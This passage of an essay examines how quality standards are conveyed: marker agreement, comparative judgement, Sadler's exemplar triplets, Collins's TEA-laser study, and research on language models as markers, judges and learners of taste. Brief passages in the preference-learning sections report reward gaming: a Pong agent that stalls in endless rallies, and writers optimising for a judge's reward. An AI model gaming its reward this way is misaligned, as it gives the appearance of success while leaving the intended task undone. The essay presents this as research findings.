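which for ten judges is 3 / 3.7, or 0.81. A reliable panel can therefore consist of judges who individually agree rather poorly. This is good news for anyone who can afford a panel, but most students get one marker, or two.

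Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, note that results are also more reliable when the works are more varied. Reliability is the variance in quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If the errors have a variance of 1 and quality has a variance of 4, the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. If the same judges make equally large errors on works whose quality has a variance of 0.25, it falls to 0.2. Judges who seem reliable on a mixed pile may therefore seem unreliable on five borderline essays. This could account for much of the contrast between the optimistic and pessimistic research, although it would not explain how a borderline second became a first.

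Some systems choose the pairs *adaptively*, matching works that have done about equally well so far, as a chess tournament matches players with the same number of points. This requires fewer comparisons but can inflate scale separation reliability. If judges decided by tossing coins, a report that won its first two comparisons would go on to face other winners, and if it won again, the model would rate it higher for beating strong opponents. Unlucky reports would sink in the same way. The values would spread out, and the reliability calculation would count some of that spread as real differences in quality. A safer check is to have two separate groups of judges build their own scales and see whether they match.

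Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, objected that the method was becoming popular, even for high-stakes tests, despite relatively little research on it. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, replied by summarising their findings on reliability and validity from a research programme Jones had led for a decade. Jones also co-wrote the meta-analysis and, with Davies, the 2023 article, so a good deal of the favourable evidence comes from people who have worked on the method for years.

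Judges may also agree for bad reasons. If every judge always picked the longer report, they would agree perfectly, but their agreement would have almost nothing to do with quality. Neatness, spelling and a confident tone could have a similar effect, especially when judges work quickly. The lecturers in *Mark my words* constantly commented on such things, including missing apostrophes and spaces used instead of tabs, but they seldom let them decide a grade. This is only mildly reassuring, because the lecturers were volunteers who knew that a researcher was recording them, and they were marking at length rather than choosing between two scripts.

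High reliability cannot rule this out, so researchers have to examine the cases where comparative judgement and ordinary marking disagree. In a study of 107 Norwegian law exam papers, Egelandsdal and Færstad applied adaptive comparative judgement to papers that already had conventional grades, and had experts review the ones on which the two methods differed.

### Language models as markers

A language model can also serve as a second reader. In *LLM-as-Judge in Education*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a marking system for pupils preparing for the Higher School Certificate, the school-leaving qualification in New South Wales. The system first matches a question to the official syllabus. It picks out the question's verb, such as "explain" or "evaluate", and looks up the education authority's definition, which for "explain" includes linking causes to effects. It then combines this with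 official descriptions of each performance band to write a rubric for the question, checks the rubric against the authority's marking principles, and marks the answer.

The system's marks were comparable to those of human tutors, and its reasons were easier to trace to the official documents. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which language models agreed with human markers about as well as human markers agree with one another, although performance varied by subject.

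This is a success for written criteria, because the documents conveyed enough of the standard for a machine to apply it about as well as a tutor. But exam questions worth up to 20 marks, set on a published syllabus, are much less open-ended than a thesis or a board report. Xu and colleagues themselves think that existing systems poorly capture teachers' implicit judgements, such as how coherent an argument is.

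Agreement with human markers is also a low bar if the markers disagree among themselves. A consistent program can agree with one tutor as closely as another tutor does without matching the best tutors' knowledge, and when it disagrees with a tutor, the tutor may be wrong. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because a model may misapply a criterion in the same way on every script, and running it ten times would not correct the error.

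### Different standards, or the same standard badly applied?

Some researchers do not regard disagreement between markers as a defect. Bloxham quotes Suellen Shay's view that the differences are the inescapable result of assessors' different perspectives rather than "error". A committee choosing a novel for a prize might want such variety, but a student whose degree class depends on which lecturer marks her essay has less reason to welcome it, since she gets only one of the perspectives.

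Judges who share a standard may still disagree because they apply it inconsistently, as Eells's teachers presumably did, or because one of them missed something. Averaging helps in these cases, because the errors tend to cancel. If the judges' standards differ, averaging mostly pushes contested work towards the middle. Bloxham's psychologists disagreed most about essays C, D and E. Each of these was the best of the five according to at least one psychologist, but their average ranks were 3.3, 2.6 and 3.1.

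Agreement is also ambiguous, because judges who trained in the same department may share its prejudices as well as its standards. Agreement is stronger evidence of a shared sense of quality when the judges trained in different places, when the length and neatness of the work cannot explain it, and when they give the same grades as well as the same ranking. Few of the studies meet all three conditions. The evidence supports the claim that experts agree on which works are better when the works differ clearly in quality, but gives much less support to the claim that they agree on the grade each work deserves.

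The manager could test whether she and her colleague share a standard by showing him page seven. If he says he had missed how little there was about the lease, and now agrees that the report should not go to the board, they probably had the same standard all along. If he says he saw the half-sentence and thought it was enough, they have different standards, and the analyst would need to know which of them will read his next report.

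## How can examples convey a standard?

If the manager and her colleague find that they share a standard, they still have to convey it to the analyst and to whoever replaces them in five years. In 1987 Sadler compared four ways of conveying a standard: numerical cut-offs, the tacit knowledge of experienced judges, exemplars, and verbal descriptions.

A cut-off such as 60 marks out of 100 is easy to publish, but its meaning depends on how hard the task was. Exam boards in England, Wales and Northern Ireland publish the minimum mark for each grade in GCSEs, the exams that most pupils take at 16. *What do I have to do to get the grade?* (Meadows, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2025) points out that the questions change every year, so last year's boundary is a poor guide to this year's. In 2024 a petition demanded more transparency after the boundaries in English language rose sharply. Written descriptions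 of a grade refer to the work itself, but they can fit several grades. The official description of grade 5 in mathematics includes "interpret and communicate information effectively", which many pupils above and below that grade also do.

Tacit knowledge of a standard changes over time, and learners have no access to it. Exemplars are concrete, but a learner who has only an exemplar must guess which of its features earned the grade. Sadler therefore favoured using exemplars and descriptions together, and he still held this view in 1989.

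By 2014 he thought that a general description with exemplars attached would fail too. Readers have to interpret the description and then work out how it fits the exemplar. A description that covers every B-grade essay cannot describe any one of them exactly, and it may leave out what earned a particular essay its B. If a department attaches a good essay to the phrase "adequate analysis", students still have to guess which paragraphs contain the adequate analysis.

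### Triplets

Sadler's replacement was a set of *triplets*, each consisting of an actual work, its grade, and a justification written for that work alone. Competent judges first agree on works that definitely deserve, for example, a pass but not the grade above. Then they explain why, in whatever words suit each work. They may use terms like "flair" or "flow", which would be too vague in a rubric, because the reader can see in the work what they mean. They needn't mention anything that didn't affect the grade.

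The work gives the words a definite referent. "Strong" could describe almost any essay, but "the strong objection on page three" refers to one passage, and a reader can see how strong it is. The work has thousands of features, and the words direct the reader to the few that mattered. Other works at the same level then show which features may vary. Sadler observed in 1989 that art students routinely get something like this because they work in open studios, where they see one another's pieces and hear what the teacher thinks of them, while students of history or literature write alone and may never read another student's essay.

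The head of a city's policy office might want new staff to learn when a two-page briefing is just good enough to send to the mayor. Under the written guidance, a briefing should have "adequate evidence, a fair account of the options and a clear recommendation". She adds three triplets of briefings to this guidance. The table summarises the briefings, but her staff would read them in full.

| Briefing | Grade | Justification |
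|---|---|---|
| **Free buses on Saturdays.** Cites one three-month trial in another city. Recommends a six-month trial with a spending limit. | Just acceptable | "One short trial is thin evidence, and the writer admits it. It is enough for an experiment that the mayor can stop. It would not be enough for a permanent scheme." |
| **Closing a branch library.** Has five years of visitor figures and a survey of users. Sets out two options and recommends neither. | Just acceptable | "We normally insist on a recommendation. Here nobody disputes the facts, and the choice between saving money and sparing older residents a bus ride belongs to the mayor. The table comparing the options should have been on page one." |
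| **New street lights.** Has twelve sources, a fair account of three options and a clear recommendation. | Just unacceptable | "The best written of the three. But the saving of £1.2 million a year assumes that electricity stays at last winter's price, and the writer mentions this only in a note on page two. The mayor would repeat the figure in public. One clause beside it would have been enough." |

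Someone who had only the guidance would probably rank the street-light briefing first and reject the library briefing. New staff can learn from the bus briefing that the evidence a briefing needs depends on how easily the mayor could reverse the decision. The library briefing shows when they may ignore an explicit requirement, an example of what Sadler calls metacriteria. From the street-light briefing, they learn that good prose will not make up for a misplaced caveat, and that the briefing fell short by one clause.

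The office should keep the briefings even after adding these lessons to the guidance, though a defender of rubrics could argue that the guidance would then be enough. "The harder a decision is to reverse, the more evidence it needs" is a good sentence to add, but a newcomer would still have to ask how much evidence a reversible decision needs. The bus briefing shows this for one case. Staff can also use it to answer questions that nobody has asked yet. If they later disagree about how openly a writer should admit to thin evidence, they can check how this writer did it.

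### How many examples, and which ones?

Sadler held that conveying a level of quality takes more exemplars when there are more criteria, because work can reach that level in more ways. For example, if a just acceptable briefing is strong on exactly half of its criteria and weak on the rest, there are 6 possible combinations of strengths and weaknesses with four criteria and 70 with eight.

Nobody would collect 70 briefings, but far fewer would do if the criteria always trade off at the same rate. Suppose the office scores only evidence and clarity, each out of 10, and that one briefing with scores of 8 and 4 and another with 5 and 10 are both exactly on the boundary. The second has 3 fewer points for evidence and 6 more for clarity, so a point of evidence is worth two of clarity. A briefing with 7 and 6 is therefore also on the boundary, and one with 6 and 7 falls just short. Two well-chosen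 works fix the boundary for two criteria, and six would fix it for six. If every combination of the six criteria can have its own effect, the office would need 63. People don't learn by solving equations, and they bring a good deal of background to the task, but the arithmetic still suggests why one old depot report couldn't teach the analyst very much.

Works near a boundary are the most informative. If quality were measured from 0 to 100, a pass at 80 and a fail at 30 would leave a 50-point range for the pass mark, while a pass at 52 and a fail at 48 would leave only 4 points. Sadler would concentrate on the line between pass and fail, then on the level needed for the top grade, and trust capable markers to fill in the grades between. But judges argue most about borderline works. Sadler's procedure starts with works that *definitely* deserve a pass, which judges can agree on more easily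 but which locate the boundary less exactly.

Once the set exists, markers can compare new work with it. Sadler drew on the finding that people are bad at keeping an absolute level in their heads but good at telling which of two things in front of them is better. Comparative judgement relies on the same ability, but it needs fixed anchors to show whether a work is good enough. If five judges each compare a new briefing with three briefings on the boundary, and the new one wins 11 of the 15 comparisons (73 per cent), the usual formula puts it about one unit above the boundary. Sadler expected experienced markers to grade most pieces unaided and return to the anchors from time to time to check that their standards had not drifted.

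### Calibrating the judges

Anchors are of little use if judges interpret them differently. Sadler's remedy was *calibration*, in which judges grade the same works and discuss their differences until they apply the same standard. *Who is involved in calibration?*, by Advance HE, a British organisation that supports university teaching, describes one procedure. Academics from different universities receive student work of high, medium and low quality from their own subject. They also receive the task the students were set and the mark a panel of experienced examiners gave each piece, with reasons. They do not receive the assessment criteria. They then discuss whether each piece meets the required standard.

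Calibration trains the judge, who will later grade other work alone, whereas *moderation* usually means checking the marks for a particular batch. *Social moderation and calibration versus codification* (O'Donovan, Ian Sadler and Reimann, 2024) describes an Australian study in which two groups marked the same three pieces twice. One group calibrated between the two rounds, and afterwards its marks were less spread out. This is encouraging, but the study was small, and the markers may simply have remembered what they had agreed about those three pieces. O'Donovan and colleagues call the evidence that calibration makes standards more consistent "extremely limited".

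They also warn that lecturers on short contracts tend to defer to senior colleagues who may influence whether they are rehired. A group of markers can then reach consensus because of rank. Partly for this reason, they would have markers look for points of disagreement instead of hurrying towards agreement.

A further problem is circularity. Advance HE's *Calibration Standards* (2019) describes a calibrated academic as one whose grading is consistent with that of other calibrated academics. A whole profession could meet this description while its standards slowly fell. Markers have no physical reference object, such as a steel ball, to measure, but if they keep the triplets, a later panel can at least regrade the old work and check whether the grades have changed.

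Sadler found a precedent in biology, where taxonomists had long tried and failed to define groups of organisms by lists of shared features. Instead, when biologists name a species, they normally attach the name to a *type specimen*, a preserved individual that they describe in detail and keep in a collection. Later biologists who doubt the description can examine the specimen, sometimes to learn things its discoverer could not have recorded, such as its DNA. The bus briefing would be useful in the same way.

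The parallel is weaker for levels. A type specimen settles which species a name belongs to, but not how different an animal must be to count as another species. Biologists decide that with further evidence, such as evidence about ancestry and interbreeding. A set of triplets has to show where the boundary lies without such evidence.

### Learning to build a laser

The best-known evidence that people must learn some things from one another comes from physics. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how seven British laboratories tried to build their own. Several people he spoke to had tried to do so from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with unpublished internal reports. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged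 staff with one. Twice, scientists tried to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser, and they failed.

Secrecy explains some of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that a published article always contains enough to prove that you have built a device and never enough to let a rival build it. Other details were missing because nobody knew that they mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives the example of a heavy capacitor, which people working from a circuit diagram naturally stood on the bench. This made the lead to the upper electrode so long that its inductance, which opposes changes in the current, stopped the laser from working. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw a metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode and built one too.

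That knowledge can now be stated in a sentence. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, calls it "unrecognized" because one person can pick it up from another without either noticing. Scientists often manage to explain it later. Collins distinguishes it from knowledge that people can convey only by pointing or demonstrating, and from "mismatched salience", where the expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear and the learner doesn't know what to ask. The manager and the analyst had that last problem with the lease. So the laser study shows that written accounts can fail badly in practice, but it doesn't show that the missing knowledge was impossible to put into words.

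The laser case also gives more support to learning from people than to learning from examples. One British group built what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed and they gave up. They had the exemplar, in effect, but nobody to tell them which of its features mattered. Even people who visited other laboratories were sometimes misled. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make, but an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which worked perfectly.

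The physicists were learning to make something, though, and could easily judge whether it worked. Collins (2010) recalls in *My Eureka Moment* that the beam of a working TEA laser made concrete smoke. When he turned to physicists building gravitational-wave detectors, he realised that they had no such test. They disagreed about whether the waves were strong enough to detect, so they could not tell whether a detector that found nothing was broken. Marking essays is more like judging these detectors.

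Personal contact alone can produce agreement. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow learning to measure how long a sapphire crystal goes on vibrating, because nobody in the West could reproduce the Russian figures. A Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow. The Glasgow physicists still could not get the result and had never seen anyone else get it, but they had become certain that the Russians were right, largely because of how carefully they worked. Collins reports that the measurement finally succeeded in 1999, on the colleague's second visit, which showed that their trust was justified. A junior marker who spends a day with a confident professor may become just as certain that the professor's judgments are right, but no later measurement can check them.

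### What examples leave open

Any finite set of examples fits many rules. Wittgenstein's pupil could claim that his odd continuation after 1,000 fitted everything he had seen. W. V. Quine made a similar point about translation. If a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, the word may mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at more rabbits will not show which. Collins applied the idea to algebra. If a teacher tried to write down every tacit rule for using the symbol x, the rules would come to resemble a list of all its past uses, which would not show how to use it next.

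If briefings differ in only four yes-or-no properties, there are 16 possible kinds, and verdicts on three of them leave 8,192 ways to sort the other 13 into acceptable and unacceptable. Learners never consider most of these, because they already have some idea of what briefings are for. Explaining a verdict rules out many more. New staff who read why the street-light briefing failed will not conclude that it failed because the mayor dislikes street lights. The explanation is also in words, so they could misread it, but the misreading would mislead them only if it also fitted the briefing in front of them.

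The more common danger is that learners copy something accidental. If all the acceptable briefings happened to open with a question, new staff would soon do the same. Sadler replied that this is a reason to show several different-looking works for each level, since a student who thinks excellent work comes in only one form has not understood quality at all. He was also fairly relaxed about imitation, because people have always learned by it. He thought a teacher can wean students off it once they have learned what they can from copying, but this assumes the teacher is still working with them by then.

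A fixed set may also exclude new forms of excellence. In 1989 Sadler did not expect good examples to stifle anyone, because he thought creativity depends on knowing the conventions. By 2014, however, he worried that descriptions and exemplars together could make an institution rigid. He left the criteria in triplets open partly so that judges could credit merits nobody had seen before. They are supposed to ask whether a new piece is as good as the anchors, regardless of how closely it resembles them.

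Checking whether a judge has done this is harder than asking her to do it. If the mayor receives a briefing that consists of a single annotated map, one reader may find it as useful as the library briefing and another may think it isn't a briefing. The three triplets don't show which reader is right, so the head of the office will have to decide. She may then add the map to the set with its own justification. Sadler allowed for standards to change, provided that those in authority change them deliberately. But the head of the office may be unable to say whether she has changed the standard or only discovered what it already required.

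## How much of a standard can words carry to a language model?

New staff at the policy office need graded examples because they have read few briefings. A language model's training data probably included thousands, along with many people's opinions of them. If the head of the office asks it for something "fit for the mayor", it may only have to pick the right standard from those it has already absorbed, rather than build one from those words. In the same way, people can hum a tune from its title only if they already know the tune.

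Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, illustrate this with "verbal economy and clarity", a criterion for jokes. To do about equally well on the same test, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) needed only the criterion's name, one with 8 billion also needed a definition, and one with 3 billion needed the name, a definition and an explanation. The three scores have wide margins of error, so this is only an illustration.

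The same researchers looked at what automatic optimisers add to prompts. These programs rewrite a prompt repeatedly and keep the changes that improve results. The optimisers were free to add anything, but they almost never explained what a quality was, except for a few esoteric concepts. In one set of 203 revisions, about three quarters mainly added descriptions of score levels or instructions about answer format. In Sadler's terms, the models seem to have needed more help with the standard than with the criterion.

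A familiar word can also fail to give a model a usable standard. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When asked which of two stories was more creative, every post-trained model failed a basic competence check that both original models had passed. On scrambled text, some kept choosing the story in the same position.

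A model's description of the standards it uses may also be inaccurate. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had DeepSeek R1 sort 30 texts into six levels, from celebrated novels to anonymous forum posts, and it placed 24 correctly. Its reasoning included praise for the writers' vocabulary. But simplifying the vocabulary of five literary passages lowered their scores by only about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, while simplifying their structure lowered them by 2.8 points. The study is small, and the model recognised six of the texts, including four of the five novels. Still, the model seems similar to Sadler's markers, who found it easier to judge an essay than to say what had decided the grade.

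### Passing a criterion from one model to another

Spangher and colleagues devised a way to measure how much of a criterion one model can convey to another through labels. The first model is given a criterion, such as "this joke ends with a surprise", and labels a set of jokes yes or no. A second model sees the jokes and labels, but not the criterion, and writes its best guess at the criterion. The first model then labels new jokes twice, once using the original criterion and once using the guess. If the two sets of labels match, the second model has recovered the criterion well enough to apply it, even if its wording differs.

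The score is the *mutual information* between the two sets of labels, which is how much you can learn about one set from the other. If half the labels are yes and half are no, the score ranges from 0 bits for unrelated sets to 1 bit for identical ones. For comparison, the researchers included simple rules that a computer program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

The researchers applied the approach to 1,270 criteria for eight kinds of work, including humour, creative writing, peer review, press releases and patents. They used fourteen models with 1.2 billion to 73 billion parameters. For each criterion, they plotted the results against the models' general capability, then sorted the curves into three groups.

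| Result as models become more capable | Criteria | Kind of criterion that is more common in this group | Share in this group | Share elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the level of the simple rules | 321 | Local patterns, such as a set-up and punchline | 34% | 17% |
| Still rising | 884 | Structure of the whole text, such as a coherent invented world | 28% | 19% |
| Levels off below the simple rules | 65 | Identity and social groups, such as parody or a comic persona | 23% | 6% |

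On these figures, words can already convey many criteria from one model to another, and may convey most of the rest as models improve. The manager's missing instruction about proportion would probably belong with the structural criteria that are still rising. Of the 65 that level off, 41 concern humour. Spangher and colleagues connect this group with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, because judging a parody requires knowing what a particular community finds familiar.

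People do not necessarily find the same criteria hard as models do. The researchers found published studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and people agreed moderately or well on 28 of those 37. Among the criteria that models transmit more easily, people agreed poorly on just over half of those with a published study. High human agreement came mostly from trained coders using a detailed codebook, so written criteria and training both helped in those cases.

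The number 65 fell to 12 or rose to 273 when the researchers measured the models' capability in other ways. When they split the test texts in two and repeated the analysis on each half, only 15 of the 65 criteria levelled off both times. According to the appendix, the curves track how far each model's labels agree with the consensus of the other models, rather than the reconstruction scores in bits. A model that understood parody better than the others would therefore seem worse at it. Something like this may have happened when the researchers added GPT-5.6, a much stronger model. It did not lift any of the 65 criteria to the level of the simple rules, and it agreed with the consensus less than the best of the original models did. But it was more accurate than any of the original models on rules with a known right answer.

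Some criteria may have levelled off because of the texts used to test them. The researchers had tested the humour criteria on short jokes from Reddit, and a one-line joke cannot show a persona that a writer keeps up for years. When they repeated the test with longer published pieces, the 17 levelled-off criteria that they could score on both kinds of text gained an average of 0.066 bits on one model, while similar criteria from the other groups gained nothing. Much of this knowledge was apparently relational in Collins's sense, because the models could use it once they had suitable texts.

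### Four labelled examples

Spangher and colleagues had expected examples to convey what definitions could not. For 449 criteria, they added four labelled texts to each definition, two that satisfied the criterion and two that did not. On the two main models, with 14 and 70 billion parameters, the examples raised recovery by an average of 0.006 bits, from about 0.04. If the labels split evenly, 0.04 bits would mean the two sets of labels agreed on about 62 per cent of the texts, and the extra 0.006 would add less than one percentage point. On three smaller models, the examples made recovery slightly worse.

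The paper's main text describes all 449 criteria as bounded, its term for criteria that level off, but its appendix lists only 65 as bounded, plus 65 similar ones for comparison and 319 others. So the result does not mainly concern the hardest criteria. On the two main models, examples helped every group by about the same small amount.

The researchers tried nine other ways of choosing or writing examples, and none beat examples picked at random. They also let the second model pass on labelled texts instead of writing a rule. On the 14-billion-parameter model, four texts recovered 0.022 bits and 30 texts recovered 0.028, compared with 0.036 for a written rule. Most of the score for four texts remained when the researchers scrambled the labels, so the labels contributed little to it.

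Another version used whole humorous pieces by 12 authors. A model received either six pieces by one author and six by others, or a description of that author's voice in at most 150 words. It then had to decide which of 40 further pieces were by that author. In the larger models, the pieces raised accuracy by about two percentage points more than the description did, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful gain.

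These results are difficult to reconcile with "show, don't tell". If definitions leave out something important that examples contain, adding examples should help a good deal, and replacing the definitions with examples should not lose information. The results suggest that the words in one of Sadler's triplets may convey more of the standard than he thought.

But in the main test the model had labelled the four examples itself, using its own reading of the definition, so it could not learn anyone else's standard from them. If the manager asked the analyst to grade four old reports and then handed his own grades back to him, she would not expect him to learn what she wants. The experiment shows that examples do little to make a model's own reading easier to pass on, but not whether they could correct that reading. This objection doesn't apply to the authorship test, because the authors were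 real, but recognising who wrote a piece is different from judging how good it is.

Even these examples seem to have helped a little with levels. Given only the definitions, the 70-billion-parameter model answered no to every new text on 121 of the 449 criteria, which left the second model nothing to recover. With four labelled texts, it gave some yes answers on 39 of those. On another criterion it made the opposite mistake and called 130 of 148 jokes absurdist. Its answers presumably reflected some of the word's meaning, but its threshold was so low that the label was nearly useless. Sadler wanted exemplars largely to prevent misplaced thresholds like this.

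The test also differs from ordinary uses of exemplars in that it used yes-or-no labels on one criterion at a time, not triplets. It used only four examples, and the models it tested, which had up to 73 billion parameters, are far behind the best current ones. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not directly test whether a criterion is tacit in the strong sense, meaning that no finite message could convey it.

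### What a description is worth in examples

In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) work out how many examples a description replaces in linear regression, a simple statistical problem in which every quantity has an exact meaning.

Suppose a report's score is a weighted sum of five measurable properties, plus random noise, and a learner has to discover the weights. A *demonstration* is one report with its properties and its score. A *description* is a rough statement of the weights. The description's value is the number of extra demonstrations a learner without it would need to predict scores equally well. Statisticians call this number an *effective sample size*.

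The value depends on the description's *specificity* and *reliability*. Specificity is how precisely the description determines the weights. If the true weights typically lie within about τ of the stated ones, the specificity is c = 1/τ², so τ = 0.1 gives c = 100. Reliability is the probability p that the description is about the right task. A detailed instruction meant for a different kind of report would still be about the wrong task.

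Suppose first that the description is certainly about the right task and that the learner knows almost nothing else. With d weights to learn, the description is worth

c + d + 1

demonstrations. For five weights and a specificity of 100, that is 106. The formula comes from comparing two errors. The average squared error is d/c for a learner with only the description, and d/(t − d − 1) for a learner with only t demonstrations. The two are equal when t = c + d + 1.

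If the description might be about the wrong task, its value before any demonstrations is at most about

p²d

no matter how specific it is. With a 10 per cent chance of being about the wrong task, p is 0.9 and the formula gives 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. That is the limit for a learner who starts with no idea of the weights. With the starting knowledge that Nguyen and colleagues assume in their illustrations, the figure is about 4.7. So a one-in-ten risk cuts the value of the description from 106 demonstrations to fewer than five. The learner cannot tell whether the description applies, and trusting it fully would sometimes lead to very large errors, so the best strategy is to hedge on every prediction. Making the description a hundred times more specific, from c = 1 to c = 100, only raises its value from 4.1 to 4.7.

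Demonstrations change this, because they let the learner check the description.

| Description with a specificity of 100 | Value before any demonstrations | Further value after 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and certainly about the right task | 106 | 103 |
| Complete, with a 10% chance of being about the wrong task | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Certainly about the right task, but covers only three of the five weights | 3.2 | 44.0 |

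These numbers do not apply to board reports. Quality is not a weighted sum of five known properties, and nobody can measure how specific "good enough for the board" is. Real instructions are also often partly right, whereas the instructions here are either about the right task or not. The analogy is still useful. If the manager asks a model for a "board report", the phrase may lead it toward the glossy annual reports of large public companies. Three more pages of detail about that wrong kind of report would not help much, but one or two reports that her board actually liked would probably reveal the mistake.

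It may also explain why examples helped so little in Spangher and colleagues' study. Their definitions could hardly describe the wrong task, since the target was the model's own reading of the definition. In Nguyen and colleagues' terms, the definitions' reliability was close to 1, and four demonstrations add little to a description that is already as useful as a hundred demonstrations.

Real models don't always use descriptions this well. Nguyen and colleagues had six models estimate an unknown average from a few numbers and a sentence saying roughly where the average lay and how precise that information was. The most specific version of the sentence would have given an ideal statistician the equivalent of about 35 extra numbers. No model gained a third of that with reasoning switched off, but four of the six came close to the ideal error with it on. When the prompt warned of a 10 per cent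 chance that the sentence was wrong, the ideal gain fell to 5.0. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 achieved that gain with reasoning, by comparing the sentence with the numbers, but only about 1 without it. In practice, instructions seldom come with the odds that they are wrong, so a model would have to guess which ones might be.

### Learning a standard from judgements

A model can also acquire a standard that nobody has described. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI systems on tasks such as scrambling an egg, where it is hard to write a formula for success. Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, considers behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot.

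A person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned a scoring function from these choices, using essentially the same formula as comparative judgement, and a robot learned to move in ways that scored well. The robot could do backflips after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers asked for comparisons because people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, as Sadler would have expected.

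Words still played some part, since in the experiments that used paid contractors, each contractor first read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. The learned standard worked only for behaviour similar to what people had judged. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to endless rallies. Nobody had judged an endless rally because none had occurred when the comparisons were collected. This case resembles an emergent criterion, and the remedy was to keep showing people new behaviour throughout training.

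In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models taste in this way, using about 720,000 pairs of scientific papers from the same field and period. The model read the titles and abstracts, predicted which paper had more citations, and received a reward for being right. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, and the model did equally well on papers that appeared after the period covered by its training pairs. It learned to predict a community's verdict without anybody telling it what the community values, although citations measure attention as much as merit.

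GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6 per cent when asked a one-sentence question, nearly as high as a weaker model trained on 720,000 judged pairs. Memory may have helped, because its training data could have included later discussions of papers that became famous. Even so, the result is good evidence that a short phrase can call up a standard that a model has already partly learned.

A general model cannot know where one person's taste departs from the usual. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare pairs of research proposals. Their system scored every proposal on six shared criteria, including novelty, depth and generality. It started from a general pattern of preferences and adjusted it to each researcher using only 15 comparisons. Researchers sometimes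 disagreed about which proposal in a pair was better, although the criterion scores were the same for everyone, so a list of criteria could not have settled whose preference to follow.

Some of these preferences could not be captured by changing the weights on the six criteria, but could be captured by conditional rules, which apply only in certain circumstances. This supports Sadler's point about interactions. But the rules the system found were explicit, so part of what the list missed could be stated once somebody had looked at the judgements.

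The results for fiction are less certain. In *LitBench* (2025), judges trained on readers' preferences between stories agreed with people 78 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the best untrained model. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used 1,800 pairs in which both texts were grammatical, factually accurate and of similar length. On these, the usual kind of trained judge scored 52.7 per cent and untrained models 53.9, where chance would give 50. Trained judges that reasoned before answering did considerably better. Some of models' apparent taste may therefore be a preference for correct or longer writing.

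Agreement on a fixed set of pairs can also mislead. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), judges that reasoned were more accurate than those that didn't on existing pairs of stories, but did worse when used as the reward for a model learning to write. Another model, trained on readers' votes, made the final comparison, so it is unclear which stories people would have preferred. As with Pong, a judge that does well on familiar work may do badly once a writer starts producing whatever the judge rewards.

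### Prompting and training on an author's works

The most striking case for examples comes from a writing experiment in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitated 50 admired authors in passages of up to 450 words, and three language models did the same from the same prompt. The researchers then *fine-tuned* one model, GPT-4o, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, which means they changed the model itself by training it further on selected material. Readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

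The study reports odds ratios, where 1 would mean no preference. For expert judgements of quality, the ratio rose from 0.13 with prompting to 1.87 with fine-tuning. Converted into the share of choices that went to the AI passage, the results are roughly as follows:

| Readers and question | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Experts: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
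| General readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The comparison is between giving a model 20 excerpts from an author's books, along with a written account of the author's style, and fine-tuning it on the author's life's work. Since the first prompt already included both examples and description, the result doesn't show that examples work better than description. After fine-tuning, the prompt gave only the author's name, a length and a summary of the content, and the name was enough for the model to write in the author's style.

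Poor control over their own habits may have limited the models more than poor knowledge of the authors did. An AI detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages and only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Experts disliked passages that looked machine-made, partly because they were full of clichés, and fine-tuning removed most of this disadvantage. Imitations were no better for authors who had written more, which would be surprising if the model had lacked information about their style. The model resembles Ryle's chess player, who knows the maxims and still plays badly. All three models date from 2024, though, and a newer one might imitate the authors well from the prompt alone.

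The expert writers were less sure of their own standards than their choices suggest. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, interviewed 21 of them, who learned that they had preferred passages by AI. Some began to question their criteria for good writing, and some moved towards valuing the process and intention behind a text, which were not visible in the passages they had judged. If someone had asked these writers beforehand to put their standard into a prompt, they might have given an account that their own blind choices contradicted.

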